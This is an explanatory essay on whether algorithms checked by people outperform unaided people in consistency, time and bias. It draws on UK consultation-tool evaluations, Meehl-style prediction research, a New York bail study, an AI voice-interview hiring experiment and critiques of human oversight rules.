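# Supervised algorithms against unaided people: consistency, time savings and bias as grounds for deployment

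## What is compared, and how the three criteria are measured

A supervised algorithm is one whose output people check, correct or approve before it takes effect. This is unrelated to "supervised learning", which means training software on labelled examples. Radiologists work with software that marks possible tumours on scans, lenders with software that scores loan applications, and civil servants with software that sorts replies to a public consultation. The decision is usually whether to keep having people do the task unaided or have an algorithm do most of it while people check the results.

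Supporters of deployment argue that a supervised algorithm is more consistent than people working alone, takes less time and is no more biased. Two UK government teams have defended consultation tools on similar grounds, in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) and the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Both tools label free-text replies with "themes", which are recurring points such as cost or road safety. Evaluators call the existing or alternative way of doing the task the "comparator".

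### People alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together

An unaided person or team does the task without seeing any algorithm's output. An algorithm alone produces answers that nobody checks. The supervised algorithm is the arrangement an organisation would deploy, and its quality depends on which answers the supervisors accept and which they change.

Separate scores for the people and the algorithm are therefore not enough to predict how well they will do together. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show why with an invented medical example. A doctor and an algorithm judge two equally common types of case, and their performance is scored by loss, a measure of error where lower is better.

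| | Type 1 cases | Type 2 cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Doctor using the algorithm, trust misplaced | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Doctor using the algorithm, trust mostly well placed | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The two combined rows have the same doctor and algorithm, and differ only in how much weight the doctor gives their own judgment on each type of case. Where trust is misplaced, that weight is 0.9 on type 1 cases, where the algorithm is much better, and 0.1 on type 2 cases, where the doctor is better. The pair then does worse than either would alone. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the pair does better than the doctor but slightly worse than the algorithm.

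Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measurements from experiments in 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. A smaller set of 171 measurements also covered the AI alone. In that set, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A manager whose software outscores the staff therefore cannot assume that staff using the software will match the software alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict the result in a particular office.

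The US medical device regulator, the FDA, already distinguishes between software alone, clinicians using software, and unaided clinicians. Its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. The agency recommends comparing clinicians who read scans with the software against clinicians who read them without it, and has a separate procedure for scoring the software by itself. It describes unaided reading as generally "the most relevant comparator", but for software that acts as a second reader it also accepts a comparison with two clinicians reading each scan. The unaided baseline can therefore be one reader or two, and a tool may outperform one reader but do worse than two.

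### What people do when they supervise

"Human in the loop" is the usual label for supervision, and it covers quite different jobs.

In the most thorough form of supervision, people approve every case. In the Incubator for AI's evaluation, a reviewer saw each reply with the tool's themes already ticked, changed the ticks if necessary and saved the result. Because the reviewer sees the algorithm's answer before forming a view, this can lead to anchoring, a bias towards the answer already shown. Some radiology software avoids this by displaying its marks only after the clinician has read the scan.

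Checking a random sample takes less time. The Department for Transport built a calculator that works out how many replies officials need to read when they review the tool's list of themes. For a consultation with 5,000 replies and 15 main themes, each present in at least 5% of replies, officials need to read about 120 replies to be 95% confident of seeing every theme. This is enough because the chance that a 5% theme is absent from all 120 is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%. Officials reading such a sample will find a common theme that the software overlooked, but they will find a single misread reply only if it happens to be in the sample.

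People can also accept the output by default and override it only when they suspect an error, but they need some sign that an output may be wrong. The Department for Transport had hoped that the language model's internal probabilities would show which theme assignments were doubtful. In its tests, the probabilities were close to 100% for all assignments, including those that human reviewers considered wrong.

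Finally, people can set the categories before the algorithm runs. Officials using either UK tool edit and approve a list of themes, and the software then sorts replies into them. The Department for Transport treats a later check of the individual assignments as optional, so an official may have shaped every category without seeing which ones the software gave to a particular reply.

These differences matter legally as well as practically, because how UK data protection law treats a decision depends on whether human involvement in it is "meaningful". In a draft impact assessment, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. An evaluation in which reviewers approve every case is weak evidence about a live service in which they check one in fifty.

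### Consistency

Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case, no matter who or what handles it, or when. The most direct test is to repeat the work. The Department for Transport cites a 2023 study by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli in which pairs of crowdworkers gave a text the same label about 56% of the time and pairs of trained annotators about 79%. Two runs of ChatGPT, on a setting that reduces randomness, matched about 97% of the time. But software that gave the same wrong label every time would score 100% on this test, so evaluators also compare the algorithm's answers with people's, using three main measures.

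An example from the Incubator for AI has four possible themes, A, B, C and D. For one reply, the reviewer marks A and C, and the algorithm marks only A.

Raw agreement is the share of yes-or-no decisions on which the two match. They match on A (both yes) and on B and D (both no) but differ on C, so raw agreement is 3/4, or 0.75.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

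The reviewer marks half of the themes and the algorithm marks a quarter. If both marked themes at random at those rates, they would both mark a theme with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and both leave it unmarked with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so chance agreement is 1/2. Observed agreement is 0.75, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In practice, evaluators compute kappa over hundreds of decisions rather than the four in this example.

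The F1 score leaves out the themes that neither party marked. It combines precision, the share of the algorithm's themes that the reviewer also marked, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the algorithm found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is 1/1, because the algorithm's only theme is one of the reviewer's. Recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 2/3.

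The same pair of answers thus yields 0.75, 0.5 or 0.67. With real data the differences can be much larger, because most themes do not apply to most replies. When the Department for Transport compared human analysts with each other, they agreed on 92% of decisions, yet kappa (mostly in a version for three raters) was only 0.52. Suppose two analysts each mark a theme on 9 replies out of 100, and only 5 of those replies are the same. They agree on 92 replies, but on 87 of those neither analyst marked the theme. Chance agreement is 0.09² + 0.91², about 0.84, so kappa is 0.51. Critics object that kappa treats professionals as if they guessed at random when unsure, and the usual advice is to report it alongside raw agreement.

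None of these measures has an agreed pass mark. A kappa of 0.7 counts as "substantial" agreement on one common scale but "moderate" on a stricter one. The Incubator for AI found some sources that put a good F1 score at 0.8 to 0.9 and others that accept anything above 0.7. F1 is also undefined when neither party marks any theme in a reply. The Incubator for AI drops such replies, whereas the Department for Transport scores them as 1. That choice raised the result by only one percentage point in the department's live pilots, but it could matter more for a question that many people leave half-answered. A score becomes meaningful when it is compared with how well two people agree with each other on the same cases.

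### Time

The saving is a subtraction:

time saved = unaided time − (set-up + running + checking + correcting)

Set-up time includes agreeing the categories, adapting the software and training the staff. Checking time includes the time people spend on correct answers, which are usually the majority. Time savings can be measured in staff hours or calendar days, and an organisation should say which, because software that finishes overnight may produce a report weeks earlier without saving many staff hours.

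Evaluations often measure only one of the times needed to calculate a saving and estimate the others. The Incubator for AI used timestamps to find that reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check and correct each reply. Calculating the time saved also requires timing people who process the same replies unaided. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, timed both assisted and unaided crowdworkers as they labelled excerpts from community conversations. Workers without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per excerpt in the main experiment, while those who saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4 took between 66 and 79 seconds. The assisted workers also had to answer a question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the slowdown, but there was no sign of a time saving.

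### Bias

In questions of fairness, bias can mean a gap in outcomes or a gap in errors.

outcome gap = share of group X that gets the outcome − share of group Y that gets it

error gap = error rate for group X − error rate for group Y

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group X and 40 in group Y would repay it. A lender that approves exactly the people who would repay has an outcome gap of 20 percentage points and no error gap. A lender that approves 50 from each group has no outcome gap, but it must refuse at least ten people in group X who would repay and lend to at least ten in group Y who would not. If it makes only those errors, the overall error rate is 10% in both groups, but all the wrongful refusals are in group X, so an evaluator has to specify which errors count.

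The Incubator for AI compared both outcomes and errors between groups. To compare outcomes, it calculated how often reviewers chose "none of the above", which was for 4.41% of replies from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% of replies from people who reported none. To compare errors, it calculated the tool's F1 scores for the same two groups, which were 0.819 and 0.815.

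Relative bias compares the supervised algorithm's gap with the gap that unaided people produce on the same cases, so measuring it means measuring the people too. Average loss can fall while one group does worse. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, the algorithm's help cuts the doctor's average loss from 0.75 to 0.45, which is also lower than the algorithm's loss alone. But on one of the two types of case, the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If those cases come mainly from one group of patients, that group would have been better off with the unaided doctor. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the combination beats both the person and the algorithm working alone, at least one group does worse than it would with the unaided person. They define fairness as equal loss across groups, and they acknowledge that how a prediction is reached may sometimes matter more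 than the prediction.

### Why accuracy is missing

For many tasks, nobody can say how often a method gets the right answer. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish several situations. Some judgments are subjective, such as whether a comment is "toxic", and people disagree about the correct answer. In other tasks, such as deciding whether a document is about sport, the right answer is what competent people say it is. In others, the answer comes from later events. A court predicting reoffending may have to wait two years to find out whether a released defendant reoffends, and it learns nothing comparable about defendants it keeps in jail.

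When doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) uses recovery after cardiac arrest as a case study of such unknowable labels, which researchers can estimate only by making assumptions they cannot verify. Models trained on different, equally defensible estimates performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions could differ drastically for patients with unknown outcomes.

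Evaluators choose a reference answer, often a human judgment, and score the algorithm by how closely it agrees. The Incubator for AI concedes in a footnote that nothing makes the reviewer's label "correct". When the reference is a human judgment, disagreeing with it lowers the algorithm's score even if the human was wrong. The Department for Transport compared its tool's list of themes with lists that people had drawn up independently, and half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some of these may have been inventions, and others may have been real points that the analysts missed or thought too minor to list, but the two can't be distinguished from the score.

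The opposite problem arises when the people who supply the reference answers have already seen the algorithm's answers. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unassisted crowdworkers. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from crowdworkers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and experts may be harder to sway, but a gap that large is reason enough to ask how the reference answers behind any published score were obtained.

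Statisticians have tried to evaluate models without a right answer to compare against. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. They set one person aside and count how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often the reverse holds. They repeat this for each person, with a small allowance for the model's lower cost. They consider replacement justified if the model comes out ahead of at least half of the people by a statistically significant margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data where different people labelled different items. It swaps one human answer in a panel for the model's and checks that agreement within the panel is no worse. Both tests can show that a model's answers are consistent with a group's, but they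 cannot detect a mistake that the whole group shares. They also evaluate the algorithm only as a replacement for a person, not with someone checking it.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what a favourable comparison would justify. Some think a supervised algorithm deserves to be deployed if it does at least as well as unaided people, because unaided people are the real alternative. Others think the comparison counts only if the test included the supervision the algorithm gets in practice, since checking can fail. Still others think that beating unaided people is not enough even when the test is sound, because both the supervised algorithm and unaided people may fall short of what those affected have a right to expect.

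## The view that beating unaided people is enough

Courts have to decide where defendants wait for trial, and employers have to choose between applicants, whether or not they have software to help. If they turn an algorithm down, people go on making these decisions as they do now, with the errors they make now. The case for judging an algorithm against those people can be set out in steps:

1. Someone will make the decision anyway. (*Empirical.*)
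2. If the organisation rejects the algorithm, people will carry on as at present, so the right comparator is present practice and not perfection. (*The prediction is empirical. The choice of standard is a value judgment.*)
3. The algorithm does at least as well as those people on the outcomes that matter. (*Empirical, but deciding which outcomes matter is a value judgment.*)
4. Human supervision can make the algorithm safer and cannot make it less safe. (*Empirical.*)
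5. An organisation should not keep a worse method when a better one is available. (*A value judgment.*)
6. Rejecting the supervised algorithm would keep a worse system running, so the organisation should deploy it. (*Conclusion.*)

The argument assumes that someone will make the decision anyway. This is plainly true of bail, but not of tasks that are done only because software makes them cheap. If a company could never afford to have staff read every employee's messages, its choice is between having software read them and leaving them unread. The argument also assumes that people will otherwise carry on as they do now, which can be wrong too, because an organisation that rejects an algorithm might hire a second reader or adopt a checklist.

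The argument often depends on the claim about supervision. If researchers tested the algorithm together with its supervisors, they have already measured what the organisation would deploy. But if they tested the algorithm alone, applying the result to the supervised version assumes that supervisors don't make its performance worse.

Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire, defends the view by swapping the roles. It imagines a world where algorithms already make the decisions in courts, lending and recruitment, and someone proposes handing them to people. But people are biased and inconsistent, and their explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. A reader who would refuse to replace algorithms with people on these grounds, but also refuses to replace people with algorithms, may simply favour whatever is already in place. The satire does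 grant that people are unmatched at spotting anomalies that rigid algorithms miss, and that they can be held directly accountable for their decisions.

### From Meehl to Miller

The evidence that algorithms do at least as well as people goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinical one.

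*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas had a modest average advantage over experts, about 10% in accuracy. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and roughly as well in most of the others. Experts did better in no more than 5% of studies, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. Defenders of algorithms can count ties in their favor, because they need the algorithm only to do at least as well as people.

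Many of the formulas were very simple. Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that a linear model could predict well even if nobody had worked out the best weights for it. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × item 1) + (weight 2 × item 2) + …

To predict how students will do at university, one could put their school grades and test results on a common scale and add them, giving each the same weight. Models this crude often outperformed experts.

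Dawes also studied what he called "bootstrapping", in which researchers fit a model to an expert's past judgments instead of to actual outcomes. The model can predict outcomes better than the expert it imitates because it applies the expert's usual policy every time, without the unexplained variation that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein later called noise.

This evidence concerns how people combine information. Reviewers of the research have concluded that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it, which suggests that people should interview and observe while a formula makes the decision.

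In *Want Less-Biased Decisions?*, Alex Miller (2018), then a doctoral student at the Wharton business school, turned these findings into a general defence of algorithms for managers. He complained that critics of biased algorithms rarely ask how well the same institutions would do without them. He offered five cases. Automated underwriting systems predicted mortgage defaults more accurately than human underwriters and led to more approvals, especially for underserved applicants. A software company's screening algorithm treated candidates without personal referrals or prestigious degrees more favourably than human screeners did. The other cases were bail hearings in New York, child-protection screening in Allegheny County and the selection of company directors.

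Miller called the results a "Pareto improvement", meaning that one policy beats another on every outcome we care about. Economists normally use the term for a change that leaves nobody worse off, which is much harder to achieve. An algorithm that reduces both jailing and missed court dates may still jail some people whom a judge would have released. Miller also presented the five cases as showing what happens when algorithms take over tasks from people, but the bail and company-director studies only simulated this using historical data.

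Critics answered that comparing accuracy and bias leaves out how organisations use algorithms. Many install them without an appeals process. In Arkansas, a woman with cerebral palsy lost 20 hours a week of home care after the state adopted an algorithm, and could not get an explanation. A court case eventually exposed mistakes in the software that affected people with cerebral palsy. Critics also objected to choosing the less bad of two options when people and algorithms together might do better than either.

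Defenders can accept much of this. An organisation can add an appeals process to an algorithm, and people's decisions can be hard to appeal too. The objection about scale is harder to answer. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, one of the critical books Miller mentions, Cathy O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who applied for jobs at several shops that all used the same personality test and all rejected him. Suppose five managers each independently reject 20% of good applicants by mistake. The chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the five shops share one test with the same 20% error rate, the chance is 20%. A study that compares error rates one decision at a time would show no difference between the managers and the test.

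Miller did limit his argument. He wrote that an organisation should keep its current process if an algorithm proves unacceptably biased by comparison.

### Bail in New York and the missing outcomes

Bail suits this kind of comparison because judges have a narrow task. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. At the time of the best-known study, New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. That study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), tested whether an algorithm could have judged that risk better. The details below are from the 2017 working paper of the same title.

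The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about a quarter for a final check and split the rest into 443,751 cases for training and 110,938 for testing. Their algorithm, a large set of decision trees, used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. It predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

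That suggests that judges were misjudging risk, but it does not tell us what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. The trouble is that researchers can see whether a defendant missed court only if a judge released that defendant. Two quantities are involved:

- what the data show: the rate of missed court dates among *released* defendants with a given record
- what the simulation needs: the rate there would have been among *jailed* defendants with the same record

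Released and jailed defendants with the same records would miss court at the same rate only if judges learned nothing useful from things the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but which is missing from the algorithm's data. Suppose that, of 100 young defendants, 80 have no tattoo and would miss court 10% of the time, while 20 have one and would miss court 60% of the time. The judge releases only the 80. The recorded rate for young defendants is then 10%, so an algorithm based on that rate would predict 10 missed court dates if all 100 were released. The real number would be 8 + 12 = 20.

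The difficulty arises only when the algorithm releases someone. If it jails a defendant whom the judge released, researchers already know what that defendant did. Kleinberg and colleagues used this and the near-random assignment of cases to judges. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 more defendants in every 100 and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The researchers then started from the lenient judges' decisions and simulated jailing additional defendants in order of predicted risk. Jailing only 2.8 more in every 100 would have matched the stricter judges' reduction, and jailing 6.6 more would have roughly doubled that reduction, to 20.1%. This comparison would mislead if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risks, but the researchers tested for that and found no sign of it.

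Letting the algorithm rank everyone is more ambitious, because it means releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes for those people using released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the New York data, however, they use "crime" to mean failing to appear in court. Under the same ranking, the estimated fall in rearrests was 11.1%.

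They also tested a worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The algorithm kept 58.3% of its advantage on missed court dates and 44.2% of its advantage on jailing. That means about 14% fewer missed court dates or a little under 19% fewer people in jail, which is still a large gain.

The results on race depended on how the researchers set up the release rule. With no constraint, 90.1% of those jailed would have been from ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9% under the judges, a difference the researchers considered small given the size of the sample. When they limited the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail, they could reduce racial disparities and still keep nearly all the fall in missed court dates. The reduction in disparities that Miller quoted therefore came from a constraint that someone would have to choose to impose.

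Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Dawes's bootstrapping on a large scale. They trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would do, without showing it any defendant's later behaviour. When it jailed the same number of extra defendants as the judges, 6.6 in every 100, missed court dates fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% under the judges. On average, whatever else the judges were reacting to in the courtroom made their decisions worse.

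Two features of the study limit its use to someone deploying a supervised algorithm. First, the simulation assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. The researchers expected real courts to use such a tool as an aid, and said only experimental pilots could show its actual effect. Second, New York judges already received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the people in the comparison were not strictly unaided.

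It also matters that the task is narrow. The paper warns against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. Predicting reoffending more accurately would not show that an algorithm passes better sentences.

The missing outcomes also cast some doubt on the older research. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the comparisons by Meehl, Dawes and their successors largely ignored the problem, for instance by looking only at applicants whom an employer had hired. Economists have since developed further methods for dealing with missing outcomes in bail decisions, for example in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023).

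### An experiment with 70,000 job applications

The best recent evidence for the view comes from a field experiment rather than a simulation. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter (13,557), an interview with an AI voice agent (40,103) or a choice between the two (13,396). The main comparison excludes the choice group and so covers 53,660 applications, as noted in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring.

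The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which listed up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
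|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| Started the job, among those who accepted an offer | 68.75% | 73.14% | +6% |
| Still employed after one month, among those who accepted an offer | 56.52% | 60.07% | +6% |

The first three rows count everyone assigned to each group, including those who never completed an interview. Counting only people who finished could overstate the AI's benefit, because people willing to sit through an AI interview may be keener on the job. In *Better Together* (2025), a separate set of hiring experiments, only about 25% of invited applicants completed an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes.

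For every 1,000 applications, the AI group produced about eight more workers who were still employed after a month. The gain came from more people starting work, not from better retention. In both groups, 82% of those who started were still employed a month later: 626 of 763 people assigned a human interviewer, and 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group.

Recruiters do not seem to have raised the offer rate by lowering their standards, since that would probably have led more of the people they chose to drop out, and fewer did. Later results support this. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. Jabarian adds in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (November 2026) that the retention advantage lasted for up to four months.

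According to the researchers, the AI collected more useful information because it followed the guide more closely. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. But 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system broke down.

Some of the benefit may have come from having someone other than the interviewer evaluate the recording. Recruiters evaluated the interviews they had held themselves, while the AI's interviews were evaluated by someone who had not taken part. A firm could also separate the two roles by having one recruiter interview and another decide, but the experiment had no such group. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored these slightly higher, averaging 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, but relied less on those scores and more on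 the language test when making offers.

Among applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a major reason, since the AI could interview people at any hour, including straight after the invitation. The AI called applicants who did not respond to the offer, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have swayed some of them towards it. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. Applicants assigned to the AI and those assigned to a person were about equally likely to say afterwards that they would recommend the firm, although applicants found the AI less natural to talk to.

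In a survey, 3.30% of respondents in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The difference was statistically significant, but it was based on 62 reports in the AI group and 22 in the human group, and only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey. Because the survey measured how applicants felt, it also cannot show whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of an offer.

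The firm's recruiters had not expected these results. When asked to forecast them, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality and 48% expected retention to be worse. A defender of this view can fairly cite this as a reason to distrust professionals' confidence in their own methods.

The operational gains were less clear. Among successful applicants interviewed remotely, the AI made contact sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.69 days to reach a decision, compared with 2.58 days when they had done the interview themselves. Hiring took 22 days from start to finish with the AI, compared with 19 without it. The researchers roughly estimated that, in a low-wage market, the cheapest AI service would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews and the most expensive would never do so.

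The researchers registered the experiment in advance, and the firm had no part in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. He said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles, so the results may not carry over to hiring a head teacher or a surgeon.

### The reply, and how a defender answers

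Most of this evidence compares an algorithm alone with people alone. Meehl and his successors set formulas against experts, and the bail study assumed that judges would do whatever the algorithm recommended. The interview experiment tested people and AI working together, but the recruiters were not supervising in the usual sense, because the AI gathered information and gave no verdict for them to accept or correct. The older research suggested the opposite division of labour, in which people gather the information and a formula combines it. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a civil servant checking labels that software has already chosen, or a judge looking at a risk score.

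A defender can answer that supervised algorithms only have to beat unaided people, not match algorithms working alone. Suppose unaided people make 20 errors in 100 cases and an algorithm makes 12. If supervisors follow the algorithm in a random half of cases and otherwise decide as they would have without it, they will make about 16 errors. Imperfect supervision has halved the benefit, but the organisation is still better off than before. Experiments with generative AI give this some support. *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 review of such experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

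However, supervisors do not choose at random when to follow an algorithm. Like the doctor in Donahue and colleagues' example, they may rely on it mainly where it is weaker than they are, and so do worse than they would have unaided. The defender's answer therefore works only if the algorithm is better than people in the cases where they defer to it, which its average score does not measure. For bail, Angelova and colleagues say it is unclear whether judges who override an algorithm are adding useful private information or bringing back human biases and mistakes.

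Some defenders would respond by reducing supervision. The satire in Behavioral Scientist includes a version of this argument, that human-algorithm teams typically do worse than the algorithm alone. If that is true of a task, letting the algorithm decide would reduce errors. But an organisation that has promised human oversight would then be defending a different system from the one it described. People may also value human review for reasons other than accuracy. In two studies covered by *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, job applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them.

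The more cautious approach is to deploy the supervised algorithm on a trial basis and go back to unaided people if it does worse. This fits Miller's concession that an organisation should keep its existing process where the evidence favours it. Waiting for researchers to be certain also does harm when the existing process is poor, because its errors continue to affect people. To find out whether the algorithm does better, the organisation has to leave some cases with unaided people and measure both groups in the same way. The recruitment firm did this within three months of ordinary hiring.

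## The view that supervision must be tested, not assumed

Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition for certain purposes if a person meaningfully reviews any high-impact decision. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Such rules rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have adopted these rules without evidence that people can do so.

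People who take this view can accept that it is fair to compare supervised algorithms with unaided people, but they reject the assumption that adding a supervisor can only make an algorithm safer. If supervision sometimes achieves nothing or does harm, a claim about a supervised algorithm needs evidence from the algorithm and its supervisors working together.

### How oversight can legitimise a flawed algorithm

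Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance, and manuals for risk-scoring tools in the United States. Twenty took the least demanding approach, restricting "solely" automated decisions. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Read literally, a rule like this stops applying once a person takes part, however little they do.

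Governments understandably want a person involved. Judges and social workers have to treat everyone by the same rules but also respond to the circumstances of each case, and these aims conflict. An algorithm applies rules rigidly, so pairing it with a person seems to offer both consistency and individual judgment.

According to Green, the great majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies require. He adds that an agency that expects someone to check the output may adopt an algorithm it would never have allowed to run alone. If the checks catch little, the public gets more or less the algorithm that the agency thought too risky. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output.

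According to this argument, supervision can do harm even if supervisors never make an output worse, because it changes which algorithms an agency is willing to adopt. An evaluator could detect this harm by comparing the supervised algorithm with unaided people, but would miss it by comparing the algorithm only with its unsupervised version.

Green proposes that a government agency that wants to use an algorithm should first publish a written justification, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green does not want governments to let algorithms run unsupervised or to ban all algorithms, but he thinks some are unacceptable however well people supervise them, for instance because they violate fundamental rights.

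A defender of algorithms can object that this holds the new method to a higher standard than the old one, since nobody required unaided judges or social workers to prove that they decide well. The dispute is partly about who should bear the burden of proof when there is little evidence either way. Green puts it on the agency that wants to make the change.

### Worse than both, between the two, or better than both

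Take again a person who gets 20 of 100 cases wrong when working alone and an algorithm that gets 12 wrong, and suppose that each case has only two possible answers. In 4 cases they make the same mistake. That leaves 16 cases in which only the person is wrong and 8 in which only the algorithm is wrong, so they disagree in 24 cases. If the person supervises the algorithm and keeps every answer they both reach, the 4 shared mistakes remain. Everything else depends on the disagreements:

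errors of the pair = shared mistakes + wrong answers accepted + right answers overruled

| Result of pairing | Shared mistakes | Algorithm's wrong answers accepted (of 8) | Algorithm's right answers overruled (of 16) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than both | 4 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Between the two | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Better than both | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The supervisor who ends up between the two follows the algorithm in half of the disagreements and cannot tell when it is right. A supervisor who makes only 10 errors has to pick the right side in three-quarters of the disagreements, while one who makes 22 picks it in only a quarter, which is worse than tossing a coin. That can happen if people trust an algorithm mainly on the cases where it is weak. Given the same individual scores for the person and the algorithm, the pair could make as few as 4 errors or as many as 28.

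The example also shows how a supervised algorithm can beat unaided people and still do worse than the algorithm alone. The supervisor who makes 16 errors accepts 8 right answers that they would have got wrong alone and 4 wrong answers that they would have got right, so they make 4 fewer errors than they would unaided. But they also catch 4 of the algorithm's mistakes and overrule 8 of its right answers, so they make 4 more errors than the algorithm would by itself.

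The better the algorithm, the harder it is for a supervisor to improve on it. If an algorithm gets only 2 cases in 100 wrong, a supervisor who catches both mistakes but overrules 3 right answers leaves 3 errors instead of 2. The pair would still make far fewer errors than an unaided person who gets 20 wrong.

Whether the loss matters depends on whether the algorithm could run alone. If the law requires a person to decide, it cannot, and the relevant comparison is between the supervised algorithm and unaided people. If it could run alone, supervision may reduce accuracy and take up staff time, so the organisation needs some other reason for it, such as giving people someone to appeal to.

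### A judge with and without recommendations

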